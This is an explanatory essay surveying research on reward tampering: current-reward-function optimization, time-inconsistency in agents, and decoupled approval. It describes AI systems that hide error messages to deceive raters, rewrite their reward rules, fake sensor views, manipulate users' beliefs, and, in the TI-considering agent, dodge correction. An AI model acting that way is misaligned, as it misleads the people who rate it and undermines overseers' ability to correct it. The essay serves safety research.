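# Protecting approval and feedback signals versus protecting the human who produces them

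## How human approval becomes reward, and what it means to protect one link

Many AI systems learn from human approval. People rate an answer, click on a post or pick the better of two video clips. Software turns those responses into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to increase that number. With this form of reinforcement learning, designers don't have to specify exactly what good work is. But a system can also get more reward without doing better work, either by interfering with the equipment that collects and scores approval or by changing the people who give it. Researchers have proposed several training methods that remove the incentive for such interference. Some protect the equipment or the scoring rule, and others protect the person's judgment.

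Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of an automated personal assistant. To make it useful, its designers have it regularly ask the user how satisfied they are, and train it to increase expected satisfaction. The assistant can do this by running errands well, but also by making the user easier to please, for instance by nudging them towards giving high ratings in general or towards tastes that follow a few simple rules. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by the same DeepMind researchers, describes one way this could happen. A user who comes to depend on addictive games has wants that are easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, so the ratings go up, even though the same user might have rejected a plan to make them dependent at the outset.

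### From outcome to number

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a trip. The outcome is what actually happens, in this case a seat on a particular flight at a particular price. The user sees only part of it, say a confirmation message. From the message they form a judgment, which combines beliefs about what happened (the assistant found the cheapest direct flight) with standards for what is good (cheap and direct matters more than a late start). They express the judgment as feedback, four stars out of five. The approval channel (all the buttons, sensors and records between the person and the learning algorithm) carries the stars to a log, where they become a recorded signal. A program called the reward rule reads the log and converts the four stars into a number, perhaps 0.8, which is all the learning algorithm uses.

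The system's actions can affect every one of these stages. The designers want it to influence the outcome, so that a better flight produces a higher number. Influence at any later stage can raise the number without improving the flight.

One link in the process is what the person sees, which can be misleading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning systems, recounts an experiment in which people repeatedly watched two clips of a system's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. In a grasping task, the system exploited a failure of human perception, and raters rewarded movements that only looked right. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that tries to install drivers for a user. The installation fails, and the assistant can redirect the error message so that it never appears. A user who takes a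 clean log as a sign of success will prefer the run with the hidden error to the run with the visible one.

Lang and colleagues also put this stretch of the chain into mathematics. The person observes o, not the true course of events s, and holds a belief B(s | o) about what happened. Each course of events has a value G(s) by the person's standards, so the value they attach to what they saw is an average over their beliefs:

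V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The probability that they prefer o to o′ then rises with V(o) − V(o′). If the training method assumes that the person saw everything, it infers from those choices a reward that measures how good events look, and the best policy by that reward is the one that looks best. Lang and colleagues assume that the person's standards, G, are fixed, so all the damage comes through the person's beliefs.

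A person's standards can also change, as they do with the addictive games. Feedback can change even when judgment does not. For example, a user may start giving more stars without thinking any better of the flight.

Further along the chain, the system can change its reward without going through the person. Kumar and colleagues' REALab simulation stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in a virtual room, so an agent can change the record by shoving a block. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the reward rule is typically a program on a nearby computer. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use such a bug to set its own score.

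Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use "reward tampering" to mean inappropriate influence on the process that produces reward, and they distinguish tampering with the reward rule from tampering with the information the rule receives. In their hypothetical example of the second kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving without having changed its reward rule. The first kind of tampering changes the relationship the designers relied on between outcomes and reward, and the second changes the one they relied on between the world and the sensor reading.

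Kumar and colleagues use a single "corruption function", which takes the feedback the user would give if nobody had manipulated them and returns what the learning algorithm actually receives. The function covers the user's mental state and the biases in their information, as well as hardware faults. Combining these is convenient for proving theorems but less useful for choosing what to protect, since securing the log file does not protect the user's preferences.

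### The path test

A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions given what it observes, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to work out what a system following such a policy might try to influence. The diagram has a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for each other variable. Arrows show causal influence, except that arrows into a square show what the system can observe when it decides.

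In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a small diagram for a system that recommends posts. The square is the choice of posts, the circle is the user's opinion, and the diamond is clicks. An arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from posts to opinion, because reading can change minds, and a third runs from opinion to clicks. The designers want the system to influence clicks only through the direct arrow, not by changing the user's opinion.

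A control incentive is a reason to influence a variable because doing so changes the reward. It exists only if the decision can affect the variable and the variable affects the reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Attendance depends on the decision and affects the results, so the lecturer has a reason to control it. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer cannot influence it. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper neither depend on the decision nor affect the results.

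The formal definition rests on a counterfactual. Keep the post the user actually sees, but give the user the opinion they would have had after some other post, d. If that swap changes expected clicks, opinion is doing work for the system. In symbols, there is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U given X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative decision d, where U is total reward and both expectations take as given what the system observes when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that nobody needs the numbers to check whether this is possible. In a diagram with one decision, a control incentive on X is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The user's opinion lies on such a chain. The opinion the user held before the system showed them anything does not, because no decision can reach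 back and change it.

If no path runs through X, the system has no control incentive on X, however capable it is. If a path does exist, the system may or may not have an incentive, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. For example, if a reward rule already gives every situation the maximum score, the system gains nothing by tampering with the rule, although the diagram still shows the path. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use diagrams to assert that an incentive is absent, never that one is present. The test also does not measure how strong an incentive is.

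A finding of no incentive is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If the designers leave out an arrow for a real causal link, the test can miss the system's incentive to manipulate a variable. This is a practical worry wherever a person is involved, because the designers know how their own code connects but know much less about what connects to a user's opinions.

Researchers still use the method. *MONA* (2025) applies the same theorem to a recent training scheme, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues use the diagrams to study honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Their example is an AI weather reporter whose developers have readings for temperature, rain and wind but none for sunshine. Sunshine influences the readings, but the developers cannot score an answer against something they do not observe, so no arrow runs from sunshine to reward, which in this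 case is a handicap. Likewise, in the trip example, the true outcome affects the reward only through what the user can see of it.

Friedl and colleagues also show a general limit of incentive analysis. They prove that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. A system that reports its beliefs and one that predicts what the evaluators would mark as true can earn identical rewards throughout training but behave differently later. The path test identifies what an objective makes worthwhile, but it does not show what a trained system has learned to pursue.

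### Protected variables and stability

Designers would like the system not to influence certain variables on a path in order to get reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a variable "delicate"; "protected variable" is the plainer term. It is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs deserve a high score, and a system that set out to shift someone's beliefs could do harm.

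One concept covers both the person and the machinery because a variable can be hard to reward for several reasons. For political beliefs, there may be no defensible ranking, or the ranking may be too vague to trust designers with. A penalty for rewriting the reward rule is hard to enforce, because a system that has rewritten the rule no longer faces the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues add cases where the law forbids the reward, as with deliberately moving an asset's price, and cases where designers keep roles apart on purpose, as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

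Protecting a variable means removing the system's incentive to control it. The variable can still change, and the system can still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a third condition for safety, stability, which means that influence not aimed at the variable is unlikely to harm it. They compare a variable that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes users type out a command before deleting a project prevents accidents but does not stop a saboteur.

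Stability is the weak point of the approach. A single counterexample can refute it, but nobody knows how to prove it, and Farquhar and colleagues treat it as an empirical matter of degree. They think it is a reasonable assumption for systems that engineers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward rule, and perhaps for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also point out that the posts a user finds most interesting may happen to be the ones that radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's politics would then radicalise them just by recommending interesting posts. The assumption looks safer for the reward program than for the user, because a system can do most jobs without touching its reward program, but an assistant cannot do its job without telling its user things.

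### Fixing a rule and not its output

Designers who protect something by holding it constant have to be careful about what they hold constant. If they worry about tampered ratings and always set the recorded rating to four stars, the assistant gains nothing by hacking the log, but it also gains nothing by finding a good flight. This is because every route from outcome to reward passes through the recorded rating, including the route the designers want. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about corruption, noting that if something overwrites all feedback with a constant, the learner gets no information about approval.

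Designers can hold constant how outcomes map to ratings. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write the reward in a state of the world s as R(s; θ), where θ is a setting that determines the reward rule. Suppose θ awards one point per star. The assistant could get more reward by changing s, for example by finding a better flight, or by changing θ to three points per star. If the designers score all outcomes with θ fixed at one point per star, changing the rule no longer increases the reward, and a better flight earns as much as before.

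Everitt, Carey and colleagues redesign their recommender along these lines. They reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, rather than for real clicks. The user's opinion is then no longer on any path to the reward, but predicted clicks still are, so the system still has a reason to find posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If the model has absorbed the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinion, that opinion is again on a path to the reward.

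A person's standards can likewise stay fixed while their verdicts vary with the work. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward as R_θ, where θ here stands for the person's cognitive state. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further showing at +100. If the reward at each step uses Bob's standards at the time, the best policy over more than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him the theories. If it always uses his initial standards, every showing scores −100 and the system does best to leave him alone.

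Fixed standards have a drawback. If Bob had believed conspiracy theories from the start, the same arrangement would reward the system for feeding them to him indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have gradually stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Their second example is a therapy chatbot that learns a client's standards while the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns after the client might have come to question them.

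Their θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and for beliefs the distinction between a rule and its input matters. Standards are part of the rule, while beliefs about what happened on this occasion are part of the input. Those beliefs must be able to change, or the user could never notice that the assistant had found a good flight. But if good work can change them, so can a misleading message. The software user who never saw the error message kept the same standards throughout, and hiding the error still increased the assistant's reward.

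Anyone proposing to protect approval therefore has to specify what they would protect, which path they would cut, and which they would leave open. In the redesigned recommender, the designers protect the user's opinion and cut the path from opinion to reward. They leave open the path through predicted clicks, including any way the system could influence the model that predicts them.

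## Current-reward-function optimization: protecting the reward rule

Designers know the reward rule better than any other link between outcome and reward, because they wrote it or trained it. They could protect it by encrypting it or isolating the computer that runs it. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter doubt that such barriers will hold as systems become more capable. They instead change the system's objective so that the system gains nothing from having a different rule later.

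### Scoring the future by the present rule

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat the reward rule as a part of the environment that can change between time steps. At step t, the implemented rule has the setting θ_t, and S_t is the state of everything else in the world. The user's intended rule is θ*. The learning algorithm receives the observed reward, R(S_t; θ_t), but the user cares about the intended reward, R(S_t; θ*). These differ if the designers got the rule wrong at the start or if something changes it later.

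A standard reinforcement learning agent at step k looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(S_k; θ_k) + R(S_k+1; θ_k+1) + … + R(S_m; θ_m)

where m is the last step. Each state gets its score from the rule in force when that state arrives, so an agent that can alter θ_k+1 can raise the sum that way. Current-reward-function optimization replaces this objective with

R(S_k; θ_k) + R(S_k+1; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k)

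The agent would still do better if θ_k gave higher rewards, but θ_k is already set when the agent acts. At step k+1, the agent plans again using θ_k+1.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, hypothetical agents that can rewrite any of their own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a chess example to show why it works. An agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command sets its utility function, which here serves as the reward rule, to 1 whatever happens. This change would score perfectly under the new function but badly under the present one, because an agent that scores every position as a win has no reason to play well. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that an agent will make only harmless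 changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges those effects by its present utility function.

The agent must be able to apply the present rule to situations it has not reached yet, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call query access. This is usually easy to arrange when the rule is a computer program. A learned prediction of reward is not a safe substitute. Suppose an agent learns from experience which rewards follow which actions, and it accidentally changes the rule a few times. An accurate predictor will then forecast high reward for changing the rule, and an agent that plans with the predictor will change it deliberately. The present rule does not forecast the rewards that a changed rule would give, so it assigns a room full of rocks only the value that rocks have now.

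### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a small grid with an agent, three rocks, one diamond and a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each setting has a tile on the grid, and the agent flips the setting's sign by standing on that tile.

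If the settings are right at the start, an agent that doesn't tamper can earn at most 1 point per step, by delivering only the diamond. A standard agent flips the rock setting and then fills the goal area with everything it can find, which earns 4 points per step. Under the user's rule, the result is worth 1 − 3 = −2.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran an experiment on a similar grid, where the agent could change the rule by pushing a word, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The standard agent quickly learned to push the word and then collected more reward than the current-reward-function agent, which did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. The current-reward-function agent learned separate forecasts for rocks and diamonds in the goal area, and the rule in force determined which one it maximised. It did not plan with a model of the world.

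Current-reward-function optimization gets more complicated when someone other than the agent changes the rule. Suppose the rule starts out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the user is walking over to correct it. If the user reaches the tiles, the agent will pursue diamonds from the next step on, even though the rule it currently plans with favours rocks. This mismatch is called time inconsistency (TI), and designers can have the agent handle it in two ways.

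A *TI-considering* agent correctly predicts its own later behaviour. If the user corrects the rule, the agent will deliver the diamond, which the current rule scores at −1 per step. If the user never reaches the tiles, the agent will deliver three rocks, worth +3. So it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though it will always act on the current rule, whatever happens to the tiles. It expects +3 whether or not the user corrects the rule, so dodging the user would only waste time. It heads for the rocks, and the user corrects the rule on the way. At the next step, the agent plans with the corrected rule and gathers the diamond instead.

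Both agents score the future by the present rule, so neither gains from inflated scores later. The TI-considering agent resists correction because the next setting of the rule determines its next action, which affects how many rocks there will be. In the causal influence diagram, a path leads from the present action to the next setting, the next action, the state and then the reward. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if the present rule will determine its next action, which removes the arrow from the next setting to that action and breaks the path.

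| Agent | Rule that scores later steps | Later actions it plans for | Behaviour when the user comes to correct a mistaken rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rule in force at each step | Actions that maximise the reward it will observe | Alters the settings and gathers everything | Protects its inflated reward |
| TI-considering | The present rule | Actions its later rules will produce | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Resists correction |
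| TI-ignoring | The present rule | Actions the present rule would produce | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds | Damages its own rule by accident |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues had studied similar agents under the names "hedonistic", "realistic" and "ignorant". They point out that an ignorant agent could accurately model how its reward rule will change and still leave that change out of the calculation it uses to choose actions.

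Developers may build a TI-considering or TI-ignoring agent without meaning to. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that SARSA may be naturally TI-considering, because it values an action partly by what the agent actually does next. They suggest that Q-learning, which uses the best available next action instead, may be naturally TI-ignoring. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found a similar split when a supervisor can override the agent's actions. Some common algorithms ignore the overrides completely, while others learn to avoid those that reduce reward.

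### The price of indifference

The TI-ignoring agent neither resists correction nor helps make it possible. It will walk across the tiles if that is the shortest route, even though this reverses its own objective, and it has no reason to repair a broken correction channel. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may know that the user will want only a million diamonds and will then try to change the rule, but it starts the process anyway because the current rule rewards diamonds. By the time the user changes the rule, neither the user nor the agent can stop production.

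*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to make agents accept updates without requiring them to ignore how updates will change their future behaviour. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. Training rewards each action by the value it would have had if the agent had refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on the way to its target. A button off the direct route disables such requests, but pressing it takes time and gains nothing under this reward, so the best action is to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown if requested.

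Hudson notes that the scheme does not strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses no reward by doing so, so disrupting the update channel has to reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. Designers can arrange this for a button, but it is harder when the update has to come from a person, because the agent may lose almost no reward by talking a user out of a correction.

The agents in the examples so far have their reward rule as an explicit formula. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that have to learn what is rewarded. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's present estimate of reward and keeps the experience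 only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy that learns from the +10 starts pushing rocks, but the present estimate of a rock's reward is still negative, so that copy scores lower and the method discards the experience.

Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, this method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Freezing the reward estimate learned from early, untampered data did as well in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where that estimate contained errors. The method also depends on the early data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed this initial training in one gridworld, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. They also warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.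 Like the TI-considering agent, the method predicts how learning would change its behaviour and blocks changes that look bad by its present standards. A user's legitimate correction could look bad by those standards too.

### Private, uninformative and state-based rules

The argument that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence later rules depends on three assumptions. The rule must be *private*, meaning that its setting directly affects only the agent's behaviour. It must be *uninformative*, so that the agent can't learn anything useful about the world by observing later settings. And it must be *state-based*, meaning that the present rule scores things like rocks and diamonds but never its own later settings.

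Each assumption rules out one way a later setting could affect the reward. If the rule is private and state-based, a TI-considering agent has an incentive to influence later settings only because they affect its own later actions. It therefore has no reason to tamper to get a more generous rule, but it may still resist correction. A TI-ignoring agent is fully indifferent to later settings only if all three assumptions hold.

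Privacy fails if others can inspect the rule and respond to it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other's code before interacting. In that setting, an agent may get a better contract by changing its own objective, and the contract may be worth having even when judged by the old objective. Something similar could happen if a user can see an assistant's settings and gives it more freedom under some settings than others.

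The second assumption fails if the agent can learn something about its environment from a change in the rule. Suppose the user lowers the value of diamonds only after seeing that the route to them has become dangerous. An agent that can't see the route would learn about the danger from the new setting, and might want the user to revise the rule more often to get such information. This gives the agent a reason to keep the settings informative, not to push them in a chosen direction, so the problem is milder than tampering. It is probably common, though, because people usually correct a rule after noticing something.

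Designers can break the third assumption by writing a penalty for rule changes into the rule. The agent then has a direct reason to care about later settings of the rule, including those a user has good reason to choose. Everitt, Filan and colleagues advise against relying on such penalties because it's hard to write one that spares only useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's code run faster. Their theorem assumes "modification independence", a single combined condition that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what the world will do next depend on its self-modifications.

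### The person who corrects the rule and the person whose ratings it reads

Current-reward-function optimization protects people in one role, changing the reward rule, but not in another. A person can change the rule by editing it directly or by giving feedback to a reward model, a program that learns from people's responses how to score outcomes. In this role, feedback affects the reward only by changing θ. A TI-ignoring agent scores its plans with the current reward model, so it gains nothing by influencing the feedback the model will learn from next.

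Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a small numerical example. A user wants diamonds, and an expert has told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. Each search for a diamond has a one-in-four chance of success, while collecting a rock always succeeds. The agent can also visit a "fool", who always says that the user wants rocks. The agent earns 1 point for each diamond or rock it finds that matches the latest feedback.

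Looking for diamonds twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Under the standard objective, visiting the fool and then collecting a rock is certain to earn 1 point, so a standard agent goes to the fool. A TI-ignoring agent scores both plans by the feedback it has already received. This makes the rock worth 0, so the agent looks for diamonds.

The same reasoning applies to manipulating the user. In another of their examples, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect asks its user a leading question, promising luxurious comforts in the afterlife to people who ask for rocks. If the answer only trains the next version of the reward model, a TI-ignoring robot gains nothing by asking. A TI-considering robot would also see no benefit in more generous scoring, but it would still try to keep its present objective. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe a variant in which the expert and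 the fool both chase a TI-considering agent, and the agent runs from both.

This protection doesn't cover accidents. A TI-ignoring agent that happens to meet the fool first will adopt the fool's rule. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore say that designers must make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback. They also propose two ways of learning the user's intended rule, direct learning and counterfactual reward, that give the agent a reason to keep feedback informative. In direct learning, the agent treats feedback as evidence about that rule.

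In the second role, the person supplies data that the rule takes as input. Suppose the trip assistant plans with a fixed rule of one point per star. If it persuades the user to give five stars for a mediocre flight, the log correctly records five stars and the rule converts them into five points. The assistant's message raises the reward by changing the user's judgment and rating, without changing the rule.

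Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give an example they label "possibly real", in which a social network optimizes for reactions such as likes and gradually erodes a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes whatever it serves. If likes only train a rule for scoring posts, and the network plans with the current version of that rule, it has no incentive to change the user in order to get a different version. But if each like is itself a reward, the network has an incentive to change the user so that they like more posts. Current-reward-function optimization would therefore offer little protection in a recommender that counts reactions directly.

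### Tampering with what the rule reads

So far, the rule in the gridworld has scored the true state of the world. A real rule scores an observation of the state, such as a camera image or a star rating. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate tampering with that input in a grid where the agent and the rule both receive only a view of the nine squares on and around the agent's position. Certain tiles add a fake diamond to the view, as though the agent had taped a picture in front of its camera. The agent's best strategy is to memorise the way to the goal area, cover its view with fake diamonds and then walk there. The diamond setting stays at +1 throughout.

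Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in the chess case. Their theorem implies that the agent will not change its utility function, but does not rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report wins.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes exploiting a badly specified reward from manipulating the process that measures it, which it calls wireheading. It argues that the first calls for better specification and the second for architectures in which agents cannot control their reward signals. Persuading a rater falls into the second category because the rater is part of the measuring process. But that remedy is hard to apply here, since designers can't put the rater out of reach of an assistant whose job is to talk to them.

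Extending current-reward-function optimization to this problem would mean having the agent score everything with the present relation between states and observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues reject this as impractical because that relation is usually complex and outside the designers' control. Designers can give the agent a copy of a reward program, but not of everything that determines what a camera will show. For a human rater, they would need an accurate model of how that person forms judgments. Everitt and colleagues consider two other remedies, which change what the rule takes as input.

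With *history-based rewards*, the reward is based on the whole record of the agent's actions and observations, not just the latest observation. If the record shows that the agent visited the fake-diamond tile before the diamonds appeared, the rule can withhold reward for them. This works only if the record reveals the tampering and the designers have written a rule that detects it. It would work well for the last section's example of an assistant that hides an error message after a failed installation, because the command that redirects the message is in the record.

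Persuasion is harder to detect this way. A rule could exclude ratings that follow a request for five stars, but most persuasion is less obvious. Suppose the assistant tells a disappointed user, "This flight is better than it looks." If that is true, the message is useful and the higher rating that follows is deserved, but if it is false, the assistant has manipulated the user. To tell these cases apart, the rule would need a measure of how good the flight is, which would make the rating almost unnecessary. Even a true message can manipulate, for example by dwelling on a trivial advantage, so the rule would also need criteria for which influences on a user's judgment are legitimate.

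*Belief-based rewards*, which Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), score what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera still knows where the diamond is, so it gets no reward for the picture. Hibbard also showed that such an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function to delude itself.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the agent's *present* beliefs about the future must determine the reward, so that it can't cheat by changing what it will believe later. If the agent now predicts that a plan will leave it deluded in an empty goal area, the plan scores zero, however many diamonds it would later believe were there. Finding the right belief inside the agent is harder. People may be unable to read its internal representation, which may also change as it learns, and the reward rule has to use beliefs about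 real diamonds rather than beliefs about pictures of them.

In experiments by Opryshko and colleagues, an agent waters tomatoes in a gridworld where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Their method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. The current reward estimate did not help on its own, because it assigned high reward to watered tomatoes and the corrupted observations showed watered tomatoes.

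A recent method for language models partly achieves belief-based reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether a factual claim was false and whether an attempted correction had fixed it. The estimates for corrections then formed part of the reward for training the model. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not increase its reward by changing its internal representations. With a monitoring system and a step that chose the best of 32 attempted corrections, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. But the probes were trained on labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search. Probes trained to imitate a grader can learn its systematic errors about some kinds of claims.

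When a human rates the assistant, belief-based reward would help most against deception. If the assistant knows the installation failed, and its reward depends on its belief about whether the driver works, it gains nothing by hiding the error from the user. The designers would have to locate that belief reliably and base the reward on the installation rather than the user's satisfaction. If the assistant talked the user into being satisfied, it would correctly believe that the user was satisfied, so rewarding that belief would reward the persuasion.

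A change in the user's standards is harder to deal with. Suppose the assistant has gradually taught its user to prefer whatever is easiest to book. The flight is real, the user knows all about it and likes it, and the assistant's beliefs about both are accurate. Belief-based reward doesn't solve this problem, because there is no false belief to correct. The designers would still have to choose whether the believed outcome must meet the standards the user has now, the ones they had before they met the assistant, or, as in counterfactual reward, the ones they would have had if the assistant had not influenced them.

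## Decoupled approval: feedback on actions that were not taken

Fixing the reward rule does not stop the trip assistant from raising its reward by influencing the ratings the rule uses. In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the assistant takes one action and asks the user to rate another, which it has sampled separately. If the action it took inflates the rating, the learning algorithm credits the rated action instead, so the tampering does not reinforce itself.

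### Approval-directed agents

The method builds on a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His 2014 article *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

A goal-directed agent compares outcomes, so it could get a high score by changing how people will score those outcomes. Arthur instead compares actions by what Hugh would think of them. If Arthur considers a plan to make Hugh more generous next week, the plan's rating depends on what Hugh would think of the plan, and his later generosity does not raise it. Christiano also expected that if Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur will do lacklustre work but will not aggressively pursue a distorted version of what Hugh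 wants.

The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano answers that the ratings are mostly hypothetical, so the imagined Hugh can have hours for each decision, along with assistants and powerful computers. *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, rates an action by how good the operator would consider it "upon reflection". In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system consults a person on perhaps 0.001% of its decisions and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. The person can answer long after the decision.

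Arthur still has to learn what Hugh approves of. In one version, Hugh enters ratings for past actions whenever he likes, and Arthur learns to predict them. Christiano thought that Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, but acknowledged that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. An action could therefore corrupt the ratings. If Hugh only rates actions that Arthur has taken, every rating of such an action will be corrupted, and Arthur will learn to predict a high rating for it.

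An action cannot corrupt its own score if the supervisor gives the score before the agent acts. Uesato and colleagues describe an agent that sends its supervisor a text description of a proposed action and waits for a score before taking it. But this requires a supervisor to be available at every step, which is impractical for a system that acts many times a second. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection while letting the supervisor reply later.

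### A model of corrupted feedback

At each step, the agent observes the state of the world, s, takes an action, a, and submits a query, k. In decoupled approval, the query is also an action, one that the agent could have taken in s. The person's true approval of it is δ(s, k). Meanwhile, the action a has moved the world to a new state, s′. The learning algorithm receives

d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

where c is the corruption function. The new state appears in the formula because tampering works by changing the world. If the agent has just pressed a button that adds five points to its score, then s′ is a state in which someone has pressed the button.

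Approval here means the overall desirability of an action, including its long-term consequences. The agent can therefore maximise the approval of each action separately and ignore later approval, which researchers call myopic optimization. A myopic agent has no reason to spend several steps preparing to tamper, but it still has a reason to tamper when a single action is enough. *MONA* later made myopic optimization its main safeguard.

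Uesato and colleagues then assume that corruption has a simple form:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c_s′

The offset c_s′ can be any size and can depend on what the agent did, but it has to be the same whichever action the query is about. They call such corruptions "additive" and "query-independent".

They also assume that the true approval is accurate, meaning that the person knows the environment well enough to approve most of the action that is best in the long run. This is a demanding assumption. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur will drive across, because that is probably the best action. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate crossing a bridge that will collapse very badly and penalize avoiding a safe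 one only slightly.

### The algorithm and its proof

Uesato and colleagues apply the idea to policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy's parameters, θ, to make well-rated actions more likely. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Set the parameters θ to zero.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for as long as training lasts.
3. Observe the current state, s.
4. Draw an action a from the policy and take it. Draw a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
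5. Receive the next state, s′, and the corrupted approval of the query, d̃.
6. Add α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s) to the parameters.

In step 6, π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, and the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the move. The action a does not appear in this step, so a high rating strengthens only k, the action that the question was about. Setting k equal to a in step 4 would turn the algorithm back into ordinary policy gradients with approval as the reward.

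The proof compares the average update with the one the agent would get from uncorrupted approval. Leaving out α, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

which splits into

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The second term can be written as a product of two averages only because the offset depends on a, the gradient depends on k, and a and k are drawn independently. The last factor, the average gradient, is always zero. Averaging ∇ log π(k | s) over the policy's own choices gives the sum of ∇π(k | s) over all actions, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The second term therefore vanishes, leaving the average update from true approval.

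If k equals a, the offset and the gradient depend on the same draw. The expectation of their product then no longer equals the product of their expectations, and training makes actions that inflate the rating more likely.

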